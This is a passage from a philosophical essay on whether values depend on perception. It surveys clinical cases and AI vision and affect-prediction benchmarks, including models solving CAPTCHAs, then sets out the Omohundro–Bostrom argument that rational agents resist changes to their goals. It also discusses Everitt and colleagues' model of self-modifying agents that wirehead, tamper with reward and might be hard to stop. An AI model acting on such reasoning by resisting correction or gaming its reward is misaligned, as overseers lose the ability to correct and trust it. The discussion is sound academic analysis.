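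Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, scanned the brains of three groups of 15 people. In those with musical anhedonia, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that is important for reward, but gambling for money produced a normal amount. Their nucleus accumbens activity was also less closely linked than usual with activity in the right auditory cortex, which processes sound. In people who loved music, the link was stronger than average.

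The natural interpretation is that the sound reaches the auditory system intact but does not engage the reward system in the usual way. The evidence for an anatomical fault is less clear. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a severe case, BW, who had less white matter than usual connecting auditory and reward areas on the left side of the brain. But the fibres there scored higher on a measure of how uniformly they run in one direction, which doesn't fit a simple account of a weak connection. The difference in BW's brain could also be a result of lifelong indifference to music, if enjoying music strengthens these connections.

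People with musical anhedonia are not completely indifferent to music. According to *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, they feel the pleasant urge to move to a rhythm as much as anyone else. So a person can lack one source of pleasure in music and still have another.

These people are good evidence that someone can perceive something accurately without enjoying it. The research leaves open whether someone can also perceive it accurately without valuing it, because the researchers measured pleasure and bodily excitement, not whether the participants wanted there to be music in the world. A woman with musical anhedonia might still pay for her son's violin lessons because he loves them, or vote to keep an orchestra open because she thinks a city is better with one.

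### Pain that does not matter

The separation is more surprising with pain, since most people would say that minding pain is part of feeling it. In 1928 the neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with what they called pain asymbolia. After brain damage, she could feel that a pinprick was painful but made little effort to avoid it. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six more patients in *Asymbolia for pain* (1988). They could all recognise pain and tell sharp from dull, but they did not pull away normally or show the usual distress, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. All six had damage to the insula, a fold of the brain's surface involved in sensing the state of the body.

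The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001) that these patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. On this account, ordinary pain has at least two components, and brain damage can remove the one that makes people want the pain to stop. Their condition would then closely parallel musical anhedonia.

Colin Klein disagreed in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), because the patients were also indifferent to threats that caused no pain. None of Berthier's six patients reacted properly to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats either. A missing component of pain would not explain why someone ignores a fist coming towards their face. Klein therefore suggested that the patients' pain may be much like anyone else's, but that they no longer care about the bodies it warns them to protect.

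Klein's explanation fits the reactions to threats better, though a defender of Grahek could say that the brain damage took away fear as well as the unpleasantness of pain. On Grahek's view, the patients have lost a feeling that normally accompanies a perception, while on Klein's they have lost a value, and the loss of feeling follows from that. Either way, they can perceive a pain without being moved to avoid it, so they are stronger evidence than people who merely don't enjoy music.

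All six patients had damage to the insula, but such damage evidently does not always produce the condition. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a patient who had lost most of the insula on both sides of his brain and still found pain thoroughly unpleasant.

### A familiar face without the feeling

A man with Capgras delusion may say that the woman in his kitchen looks exactly like his wife but is an impostor. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that such patients still recognise faces but no longer have the emotional response that a familiar face normally produces. To test this, Ellis, Young and colleagues measured how much five patients sweated when they saw photographs of faces. Healthy people and psychiatric patients without the delusion responded more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, but the five patients did not.

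People who cannot recognise faces sometimes show the reverse. In 1984 Russell Bauer tested a man who could no longer identify familiar faces after a head injury. When Bauer showed him a face and read out five names, the man could only guess which was right. Yet his skin responded most strongly to the correct name about 60 per cent of the time, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. So the brain's response to a familiar face and the knowledge of whose it looks like can each occur without the other.

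The missing response cannot fully explain the delusion. Daniel Tranel and colleagues found that patients with damage to a lower central part of the frontal lobes also fail to respond more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but these patients don't conclude that their relatives are impostors. Max Coltheart and other psychologists therefore think that people with Capgras delusion have a second problem, which stops them from rejecting an implausible belief.

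In many cases, a man with the delusion still seems to love his wife but no longer believes that the woman in front of him is her. Patients may worry about where the real person has gone, and Madame M., whose case gave the delusion its name in 1923, went to the police about her missing family. Their difficulty in identifying the person they value resembles Wentworth's problem of working out what in the world a value refers to. It also suggests that feeling may help people to recognise things in the first place, as well as adding value to things they have already recognised.

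### Gaining sight as an adult

Sidney Bradford, whom researchers called S.B., lost his sight at ten months and regained it at 52, when surgeons gave him new corneas. Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace studied him and published *Recovery from Early Blindness* in 1963. Before the operation he was a cheerful, active man who liked making things with tools and cycled with a friend's hand to guide him. He had spent most of his life looking forward to seeing.

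He could soon recognise capital letters, which he had learned by touch as a boy, but he found faces hard to read. At the Science Museum in London, he could make little sense of a lathe in a glass case until an attendant let him run his hands over it. Then he stood back and said he could see it. He enjoyed bright colours but found the world drab, and flaking paint and small blemishes upset him. Streets he had crossed confidently when blind now terrified him. In the evenings he often didn't bother to turn on a light. He became depressed and died less than two years after the operation.

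Some of this was a change in his beliefs. He had expected sight to be wonderful and found it often disappointing. He may have wanted the same things as before and learned that sight was a poor way to get them. His pleasure in bright colours and his dislike of flaking paint look more like new preferences, since he could not have had either before. Neither seems to derive from an older preference combined with a new belief, so both are plausible examples of value change.

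S.B. is only one case, but his shows that gaining sight does not always make a person's life better in their own judgment. It does not show how often gaining sight makes people unhappy, or why it made him unhappy. Gregory and Wallace thought that what had seemed like achievements in a blind man now looked trivial to him, and that he had begun to realise how much he had missed. If so, he suffered from comparing himself with other people as much as from anything he saw. Other patients in the older literature also became depressed, but doctors were probably more likely to write about patients with striking reactions.

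Michael May, who went blind at three and regained sight in one eye at 43, did not become depressed as S.B. did. Ione Fine and colleagues found in 2003 that he could see colour and movement well but still had great trouble recognising faces and everyday objects. May had been an expert skier when blind, and after regaining sight he at first shut his eyes on difficult slopes because seeing them frightened him. Both men had settled interests before their sight was restored, and each sometimes preferred to pursue them using his old way of perceiving.

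### How values affect what people notice

Values also influence perception. Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis demonstrated one form of this influence in *Value-driven attentional capture* (2011). They first had people search for a red or green circle on a screen. Finding one colour usually earned five cents, and finding the other usually earned one. Later, the participants had to look for an odd shape instead, and neither colour nor money was involved in the task. But when a circle in the well-paid colour appeared among the other shapes, they took about one or two hundredths of a second longer to find the target. Anderson and Yantis found that the effect could last more than half a year.

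Li Sha and Yuhong Jiang objected in 2016 that the participants had also spent a long time practising finding those colours, and that the practice alone might have made the colours distracting. In their version of the experiment, high-reward colours were no more distracting than low-reward ones. Anderson and Madeline Halpern repeated the original design in 2017 with a larger sample. They found that high-reward colours were more distracting than low-reward ones, and that colours were not distracting after training without rewards. This answers the objection for the original design, although the effect is small enough that modest changes to the experiment may hide it.

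Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that wanting something changes how it looks. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning reported in 2010 that desirable things seem closer. In one experiment, people throwing a beanbag at a gift card on the floor threw it less far when the card was worth $25 than when it was worth nothing. Frank Durgin and colleagues replied that people may simply choose to throw differently when there is something to win.

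Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl generalised this kind of criticism in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They argued that researchers in hundreds of studies had mistaken effects on judgement, memory, attention or willingness to please the experimenter for effects on what people see. One of their tests followed up a report that people who recall doing something unethical rate a room as darker. Firestone and Scholl had people give their rating by choosing a matching grey patch instead of a number. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches as well, and the two effects should cancel out. But people still chose a darker patch, so the effect can't have been on how things looked.

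Critics replied that Firestone and Scholl had defined perception too narrowly. Gary Lupyan argued that thoughts and goals affect perception partly through attention, so it makes little sense to set attention's effects aside. Marisa Carrasco and colleagues had found in 2004 that when people's attention is drawn to one of two striped patches, the stripes in that patch seem to have more contrast. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention can change what people see, but they compare it to moving one's eyes, which also changes what people see but doesn't show that thought affects how vision works.

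This dispute doesn't affect Anderson's experiment, which concerns attention and doesn't depend on any claim about how red looks. The experiment gives some support to one interpretation of the reply's third premise, that a person's standards and perceptions shift together. But the participants no longer had any reason to want the red circle. It had been valuable before, and it captured their attention even though this interfered with what they were now trying to do.

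### How much perception evaluation needs

Nobody in these studies lacked all of their senses. The blind participants could touch, hear and smell, and they had learned a language by hearing it or reading Braille. A person who had never perceived anything could not have learned a language to answer a researcher's questions, so this kind of evidence can't prove that every value depends on perception. However, other senses do seem able to replace vision for most purposes. Men's concern with a partner's looks is the clearest exception, though blindness reduced that concern without removing it.

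Musical anhedonia and pain asymbolia count against the view that ordinary perception is enough to make someone enjoy or avoid things. A defender of the first premise could still say that real recognition includes the feeling, so someone unmoved by a melody has failed to perceive all of it. Similarly, if emotions are perceptions of value, as Tappolet holds, a person with musical anhedonia might be blind to the value of music as other people are blind to red. But a colour-blind person can discover their mistake with an instrument that measures light, while no instrument measures how good a melody is, so it is hard to tell whether someone who doesn't enjoy music is missing something or just has different tastes.

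## How far algorithms reproduce human perception and feeling

The reply's second premise is that algorithms capture only a small part of what people do when they recognise images. Its writer, in *Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, called what we can currently describe algorithmically "only a pale shadow of the human function". As proof, the writer offered reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the CAPTCHA, which asks website visitors to pick out the squares that contain, say, traffic lights. The reasoning is that programs would pass this test if they could see as people do.

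### What happened to reCAPTCHA

Algorithms can now pass CAPTCHA tests. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported that a program built from publicly available software could solve 100 per cent of the tests in reCAPTCHA's second version, compared with 68 to 71 per cent in earlier research. They found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and the program had to solve to pass. According to United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI*, general-purpose vision models now solve the same puzzles on real websites in two or three seconds.

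The program did not need especially good vision to pass. It correctly identified which of 13 kinds of object a picture showed on its first guess 82.4 per cent of the time, and a visitor who makes a mistake can usually try another puzzle. Plesner and colleagues also found evidence that the test relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history, so it could reject a program that had recognised every object. reCAPTCHA was therefore weak evidence about machine vision even when it kept most programs out, and a program that passes may still see very differently from a person.

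Websites have been moving away from picture puzzles. The third version of reCAPTCHA scores visitors on how they use the page instead of showing them puzzles. Communications of the ACM's *Verification systems face an identity crisis* describes research into behaviour, cryptographic proofs and digital identities as replacements. Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What’s next?* reports that Google began testing a new kind of check in June 2026.

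### Image tests in late 2026

Some picture tests were still difficult for programs in 2026. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent on average, but it averaged 62 per cent on harder versions of five of the puzzles. On eight of the original ten, its average fell from 88 to 24 per cent when the test also checked whether its clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. This last drop is little evidence about perception, because a model could find the right answer and still fail the check.

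Reports about newer models are mixed. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to register an account on a software site and was stumped by a CAPTCHA that asked for the shape that did not match the others. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. In the same month, an OpenAI developer reported that GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 stages of the CAPTCHA game I'm Not a Robot, according to Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026).

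In 2024, Plesner and colleagues suggested that puzzles from the Abstract Reasoning Challenge might still distinguish people from programs. People could solve 80 per cent of them and the best programs 31 per cent. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in unfamiliar environments whose rules they have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 per cent of its levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. These puzzles test reasoning more than eyesight, but they were a leading candidate to replace reCAPTCHA as a way of telling people from programs.

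The best recent evidence for the premise comes from *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,813 images in which the viewer has to combine scattered or disguised cues to see, for example, a word concealed in a landscape or an animal drawn in typed characters. Seven people who tried a sample of 120 images got 66 per cent right on average. The 11 models tested averaged 19 per cent on the full set, and the best got 30 per cent, although the same models named animals in ordinary photographs 78 per cent of the time. People found animals hidden in scenes 80 per cent of the time, while no model found more than about 5 per cent of them, even though the models nearly always described the surrounding scene correctly.

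The gap is large, but Pu and colleagues chose the images in a way that favours people. They discarded images in which people could not recognise the target, but not those in which the models could not. Even so, the best model beat the human average on four of the 12 kinds of image, including mirrored text, where it scored 79 per cent and people averaged 37. Pu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's latest models, so their results do not show that current models fail. But newer models do not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.5 scored 16 per cent and the older GPT-5.1 scored 22.

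Pu and colleagues also built a trial CAPTCHA from such images. People solved 66 per cent of its puzzles, and three models averaged 21 per cent. The test does not tell people from programs very well, because a website that allowed one attempt would turn away about a third of its human visitors.

### Naming alike and seeing alike

A traffic-light CAPTCHA tests whether a program gives the right labels. Two people can agree on labels and still differ in which things seem alike. In a card-sorting study by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted people knew the same 30 animals by name, but their groupings by colour had little in common. A program might likewise name a cow, a Dalmatian and a wolf correctly but treat the two spotted animals as the most similar. It would then fail to match the similarity structure of human vision, which is the pattern of what looks more or less like what.

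Similarity affects how people value things because their feelings about one thing spread to others that resemble it. Someone bitten by an Alsatian will probably be more nervous of a wolf than of a poodle. A program that grouped animals by their markings would wrongly predict which other animals that person would fear.

Mistakes can reveal differences of this kind. Pu and colleagues turned the same animal photographs into two sorts of puzzle, one showing the animal as a few black and white patches and the other redrawing it in typed characters. People found them about equally hard, getting 71 per cent of the patch puzzles and 69 per cent of the character puzzles right. The models averaged 77 per cent on the patches and 14 per cent on the characters. Six of the 11 models did better on the patches than on ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the patches keep an animal's overall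 shape while removing distracting texture, whereas a viewer of the characters has to assemble the shape from many small symbols. Each human figure comes from only 35 answers, but the gap between the models' two scores is far too large for that to matter much.

The models also differed from one another, so there is no single machine way of seeing to compare with human perception. GPT-4o recognised 47 per cent of the animals in typed characters, while GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the highest score overall, recognised none. A model's rank on one of the 12 kinds of image correlated only weakly with its rank on another, at 0.16 on average.

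### Predicting feelings from pictures

A program could match both the labels and the similarities and still leave out how pictures make people feel. In 2019, Kragel and colleagues described an early attempt to predict these feelings with a neural network. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, it could tell apart video clips that evoked 11 different emotions, and its output also predicted how pleasant and how arousing people found a separate set of images, though the network had been built to recognise emotions.

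Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested how well networks trained only on images could predict people's ratings of pictures. They mainly used 900 photographs that hundreds of people had rated for valence (pleasantness), arousal and beauty. They also used beauty ratings of a second set, which included paintings and faces. Of the 180 networks they tested, 160 had been trained on images alone, for example to name the objects in them.

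They showed a network each photograph and recorded the numbers one of its layers produced. Without changing the network, they then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that matched people's average ratings, a method called a linear readout. They set the weights using every photograph except one, predicted the rating of that one, and repeated this for each photograph.

No method could predict the ratings perfectly, because a different group of people would have given slightly different averages. Conwell and colleagues therefore calculated the share of explainable variance, *s*, from the correlation *r* between predicted and actual ratings and the reliability *R* of the ratings themselves:

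*s* = *r*² / *R*².

For the beauty of the 900 photographs, the average object-recognition network had an *r* of 0.746, and *R* was 0.989. Squaring both and dividing gives 0.557 / 0.978, or about 57 per cent of the explainable variance. The figures for arousal and valence were 51 and 45 per cent. The best purely visual network reached 73 per cent, averaged over all the ratings, though that figure is probably slightly too high because the network was picked as the best of 160. Conwell and colleagues say that such networks explain a majority of the explainable variance, which is true overall but not of the average network's predictions of valence.

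Networks predicted people's feelings about pictures far better after learning from images than with random weights, and those that learned without labels did as well as those trained to name objects. Similarly, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports units that respond selectively to emotional pictures in a network trained only to recognise objects, but not in an untrained one. Learning from images evidently leads a network to arrange pictures in a way that helps predict how people feel about them.

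This does not show that the networks had learned which pictures are pleasant. A network that has learned to tell snakes from sunsets produces different numbers for the two, but those numbers don't indicate which is unpleasant. That information comes from the human ratings used to set the weights. If everyone's feelings were reversed, so that the best-loved photographs became the most hated, the same network would predict the new ratings equally well if the sign of every weight were flipped. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about behaviour used the same kind of reversal.

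Conwell and colleagues infer that perception shapes feeling more than many psychological theories allow. Their result supports this only indirectly, because the networks may succeed by distinguishing the things people have feelings about, regardless of what produces those feelings in people.

A network that had learned to match pictures with captions did better still, at 87 per cent. However, it had learned from about 400 million pictures, and captions such as "a beautiful sunset" may have taught it something about feelings directly. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks that had learned from the same pictures with and without captions, the captions added at most about 5 percentage points.

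### Asking a model how people will feel

Researchers can ask vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, to rate an image directly, so these models need no readout. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on two established sets of photographs and one set of AI-generated images. Seven of the models also predicted how an average person would rate each image. For valence, their predictions correlated with people's ratings at an average of 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.89 on the other. The correlations were much lower for arousal (0.52 on both sets) and surprise (0.39 and 0.54). People agree less about arousal than about valence, but this explains only part of the shortfall, because Nowicki and colleagues estimated that, on the first set, one half of the raters' arousal ratings would correlate with the other half's at 0.85.

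The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react, which a correlation may not show. If people rate three pictures 2, 3 and 4 and a model predicts 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is two points too high. On the first set of photographs, the average error for arousal was about two points on a nine-point scale.

Conwell's networks had predicted arousal slightly better than valence, so pictures seem to contain a good deal of information about arousal. One possible explanation for the difference is that the readout was fitted to real ratings and so captured how people use the scale, whereas a vision-language model had to infer what raters meant by "arousal". This is only a guess, because the two studies used different photographs. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model that Nowicki and colleagues tested and one of the newest, reached 0.74 for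 arousal and 0.82 for surprise on the second set of photographs. Later models may well do better.

### One person's feelings

These are all predictions of averages. An average can be easier to predict than individual responses, because people's peculiarities cancel out. The average network in Conwell and colleagues' study came closer to the group's beauty ratings of the 900 photographs than 74 per cent of the individual raters did. But a man who nearly drowned as a child may hate a photograph of a beach that most people love, and an algorithm couldn't predict this from the photograph alone.

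When Conwell and colleagues fitted the readout to one person at a time, the average correlation for beauty fell to 0.43, or about 18 per cent of the variance in a person's ratings, compared with 56 per cent for the group. Individual correlations ranged from −0.08 for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable. Some of the fall is due to having less data, since each person had rated only about 225 photographs. But everyone had rated about the same number, and the networks did worst with the people whose taste was least like the group's. Much of what the networks capture therefore seems to be shared taste.

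Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, sex, country and current mood, which had small and inconsistent effects on the predictions. Adding only age, sex and country often made the predictions worse. They describe this as a pilot that cannot support strong conclusions. Such facts were unlikely to help much, since a model cannot infer that the man nearly drowned from his being 45 and Portuguese. A model given his life story might do far better.

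### Predicting a value and having one

A readout can give a high number to a photograph of a beach without the network wanting anything, just as a wine merchant who never drinks can learn to predict which bottles a customer will enjoy. The readout causes no choices, so it is not a preference in Strohmaier and Messerli's sense. The networks are a more extreme case than people with musical anhedonia, who still care about many things besides music.

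Someone could connect the readout to a program that always chose the picture with the highest predicted rating. That program would at least behave as if it wanted something, but pursuing pictures that people rate highly is different from wanting clean beaches. AI agents that pursue goals may have values of some kind, but how accurately they predict human ratings does not show whether they do.

Predictions made from pictures also have a limit that better technology would not remove. A program that has only the image must give the same score to a real photograph of the sick daughter smiling and to a perfect forgery. To capture her father's world-based values, it would also need to model what the pictures were evidence for and how much he cared about it.

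### Whether the gap matters

The premise is about what people can "currently" describe, so it doesn't establish what algorithms can ever do. A small grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a finite number with about 24,000 digits. A table listing how a given person would rate each form at a given moment would be an algorithm for that person's ratings. Nobody could build the table, and it would feel nothing, but it shows that the ratings are computable in principle and that the obstacle is finding a compact version.

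"Describe" is also ambiguous, because describing a function can mean running it or understanding it. Programs have already described a good deal of human image recognition in the first sense. People have made less progress in the second, both with machines and with themselves. For example, engineers didn't write the rule a network uses to recognise a traffic light. They wrote a procedure for learning from examples, which produced a long list of numbers that specifies the network completely but doesn't explain how it works.

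*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) argues that AI models will inevitably learn any task that people can label on a large scale. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the argument helps explain why models learned to recognize traffic lights early. Millions of people can label a traffic light, and CAPTCHAs have been used to collect those labels. One man's feelings are harder to learn because only he can label them, and his answers may change as he does so.

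Suppose all of these gaps closed, and a program could reproduce everything about how Gandhi evaluates things. It would correctly predict that he would refuse the murder pill. A second program, copied from the man he would become after taking the pill, would correctly predict that he was glad he had taken it. Having both programs would not settle which evaluation should decide whether he takes the pill, and that question would be just as open if programs could never reproduce human perception.

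The premise may instead have been meant to cast doubt on whether people fit the argument that rational agents keep their values. The theorists who make that argument imagine an agent with an explicit utility function, and nobody can write out a person's utility function. But an agent can protect values that it cannot state. A mother who cannot define love can still refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to her child.

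An unwritten function makes small changes harder to check. If the drug were supposed to cure her anxiety and change nothing else, she could not compare her values line by line before and after. She could only test her reactions to the cases she happened to think of, and her love for her child might be intact in all of those but weaker in others.

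## The argument that a rational agent keeps its values

The best-known argument for goal preservation comes from research on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has four steps:

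1. An agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and this goal concerns the future.
2. In the future, the agent will act on whatever final goals it has then.
3. It will therefore probably achieve more of its present goal if it still has that goal later.
4. The agent can foresee this, and it chooses whichever option best serves its present goal.

The agent therefore has a reason to keep its goal and to stop others from changing it, even if it feels no attachment to the goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with other things they want.

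A participant in *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* illustrated the argument with an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and has enough steel for a million. If it abandoned its goal, it would make few or none. If it came to value staples as well, it might use half the steel on them and make only 500,000 paperclips. Its later self might be delighted with the staples, but the AI doesn't consider that when it decides. It compares its options by how many paperclips each will produce, so it keeps its goal unchanged.

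Some changes would be worse than abandoning a goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. But the argument applies only to final goals. The paperclip AI would switch from steel to aluminium if aluminium became cheaper.

### When an agent would change its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent's goal may be about its own goals, as when someone wants to become motivated by compassion. Storing a complicated utility function may also take a lot of resources, and an agent could save some by deleting parts it never expects to use.

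Exceptions also arise because other agents respond to an agent's goals. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will steal half its wire. It then expects 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 500 = 750 paperclips. If it came to value revenge for its own sake, and could prove this to the rival, the chance of a theft might fall to 10 per cent. Revenge would use up resources and might leave it with only 200 paperclips after a theft, but it would now expect 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 920. The AI should therefore come to value revenge, because it can expect to end up with more paperclips if it does.

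A LessWrong commenter objected that an agent that makes such a commitment is just following its utility function. That is true when it makes the commitment. But if the rival steals the wire anyway, the agent will pursue revenge even though this means making fewer paperclips. Its original utility function would never have favoured revenge at that point.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that an agent may accept a change to its goals to avoid something worse. A defeated military system might let the victors change some of its goals if they would otherwise destroy it, and a very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products for money.

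In all of these cases, the agent uses its present goals to decide whether to change them. These cases are exceptions to the conclusion that the agent will keep its goals, but they don't support the other standard in the LessWrong question, under which a change is rational if the new utility function would yield more utility.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can change its goals without any failure of instrumental rationality, which is taking the means to one's ends. Suppose a man who wants to learn Greek studies every day, then one morning gives up this goal and sells his textbooks. He was never instrumentally irrational, because he took the means to his goal while he had it, and he sold the books only after he had given it up.

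One could reply that he still had the goal when he decided to give it up, and giving it up was a poor way to learn Greek. But this assumes that he should have decided by asking what would best serve that goal, which is the fourth step of the argument. Southan and colleagues seem right that taking the means to one's ends does not require deciding this way. Their objection is weaker against a prediction about artificial agents. An agent built to choose all its actions, including changes to itself, by its present goal will usually keep that goal, whether or not rationality requires it to.

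Gandhi may have a different reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to murder. Southan and colleagues allow that someone who believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to become a person who would bring it about. This reason depends on a moral belief, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that simply wanted paperclips.

### A mathematical version

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states the argument mathematically. At each step in the model, the agent acts and the environment responds with a percept. The agent's utility function then gives the step a score between 0 and 1, based on the history of actions and percepts so far. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies each score by a discount factor, *γ*, once for every step it is away. If *γ* is 0.9, a perfect score is worth 1 now, 0.9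 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after.

Each action has two parts:

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

The first part, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>, is something the agent does in the world, such as making a chess move. The second, *u*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, is the agent's utility function at the next step. To keep its utility function unchanged, the agent chooses the same one again. In this model, the agent can adopt any utility function at any time, which is far more than any real agent could do.

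Everitt and colleagues compare three ways such an agent could value its future. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the history of moves and percepts after one step, *h*<sub>2</sub> the history after two, and so on, and let E stand for expected value.

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have adopted by then:

E[*u*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>) + *γu*<sub>3</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>) + *γ*²*u*<sub>4</sub>(*h*<sub>3</sub>) + …].

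An ignorant agent scores every step by its current function, *u*<sub>1</sub>, but predicts its future as if it would always choose moves the way it does now:

E<sub>ignorant</sub>[*u*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>) + *γu*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>) + *γ*²*u*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>3</sub>) + …].

A realistic agent also scores every step by *u*<sub>1</sub>, but it foresees that a new function would lead it to choose different moves:

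E<sub>realistic</sub>[*u*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>) + *γu*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>) + *γ*²*u*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>3</sub>) + …].

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever by typing a command. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the agent expects an average score of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly. The total is then 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that if it used the command, it would play carelessly from the next step onwards and average 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

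| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 even if it never wins another game. The realistic agent still chooses its current move properly, so it counts 0.6 for that move. It then adds the value of careless play from the next move on, which is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, discounted by one step.

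### Three theorems

Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the first row by showing that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a function that gives every possible history a score of 1. No score can be higher than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*), and adopting the constant function achieves that value. The agent can then make any moves it likes. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and people might struggle to stop it.

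The apparent gain from 6 to 10 is as arbitrary as the woman's gain when she reversed her ranking of careers. A function that gave every outcome 0 would leave the agent just as indifferent between outcomes, but adopting it would have a hedonistic value of 0. So the agent is pursuing high numbers rather than satisfying any preference.

Another exchange in *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* is about this difference. One participant asked whether an AI programmed to maximise a variable called Utility would edit its own code. The reply was that utility is the agent's actual goal, not a variable in the program. On that view, the hedonistic agent's actual goal is a high number, and it keeps that goal however often it rewrites the function that produces the number.

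Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent, which is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same. The agent predicts that it will make the same moves whichever function it adopts, so it expects the same percepts and the same scores either way. Because it is indifferent, it may damage itself by accident. A man makes a similar mistake if he tries an addictive drug on the assumption that next week he will decide whether to take it again just as he would today.

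The main result, Theorem 16, is that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally by *u*<sub>1</sub> will go on doing so after any modification it makes to itself. This is not obvious, because at the second step the agent judges by *u*<sub>2</sub>, and might approve a *u*<sub>3</sub> that the original agent would have rejected. A series of changes, each acceptable at the time, could in principle take the agent's values arbitrarily far from *u*<sub>1</sub>.

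The proof rules this out one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally by *u*<sub>1</sub> until now and is considering a new policy (a rule for choosing its future actions) that would be worse by *u*<sub>1</sub> after at least one possible percept. It could instead take the same action now and keep its old policy, which would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other. Since the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, the old policy has a higher expected value, and an agent choosing optimally would not adopt the new one. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

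Suppose the chess agent's opponent has a 90 per cent chance of playing a familiar opening and a 10 per cent chance of playing an unfamiliar one. With its old policy, the agent expects a future worth 6 after the familiar opening and 5 after the unfamiliar one. With a new policy, it would expect 6 and 4. The score for the current move is the same either way, so it can be left out. The old policy is then worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5) = 5.31 and the new one 0.9 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4) = 5.22, so the agent keeps the old policy.

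The theorem implies that the agent will preserve the quality of its choices, but not necessarily the function itself. The agent may rewrite its program to run faster, provided it still acts as well. It may even adopt a policy under which it would act badly in situations it will never reach. Similarly, a woman who valued only her choices and their results could agree to lose her love of music if she were certain she would never again have a choice involving it.

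The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the chess agent will play chess. The agent's original utility function scores the reward it receives, so the agent might keep that function and tamper with the chess program that sends the reward. This is the delusion-box problem again, and preserving a percept-based utility function doesn't solve it.

### Modification independence

The proof relies on an assumption called modification independence, which has two parts. First, the agent's utility depends on its moves and percepts but not on whether it has modified itself. Second, the agent believes that modifying itself does not change how the environment will respond to its moves.

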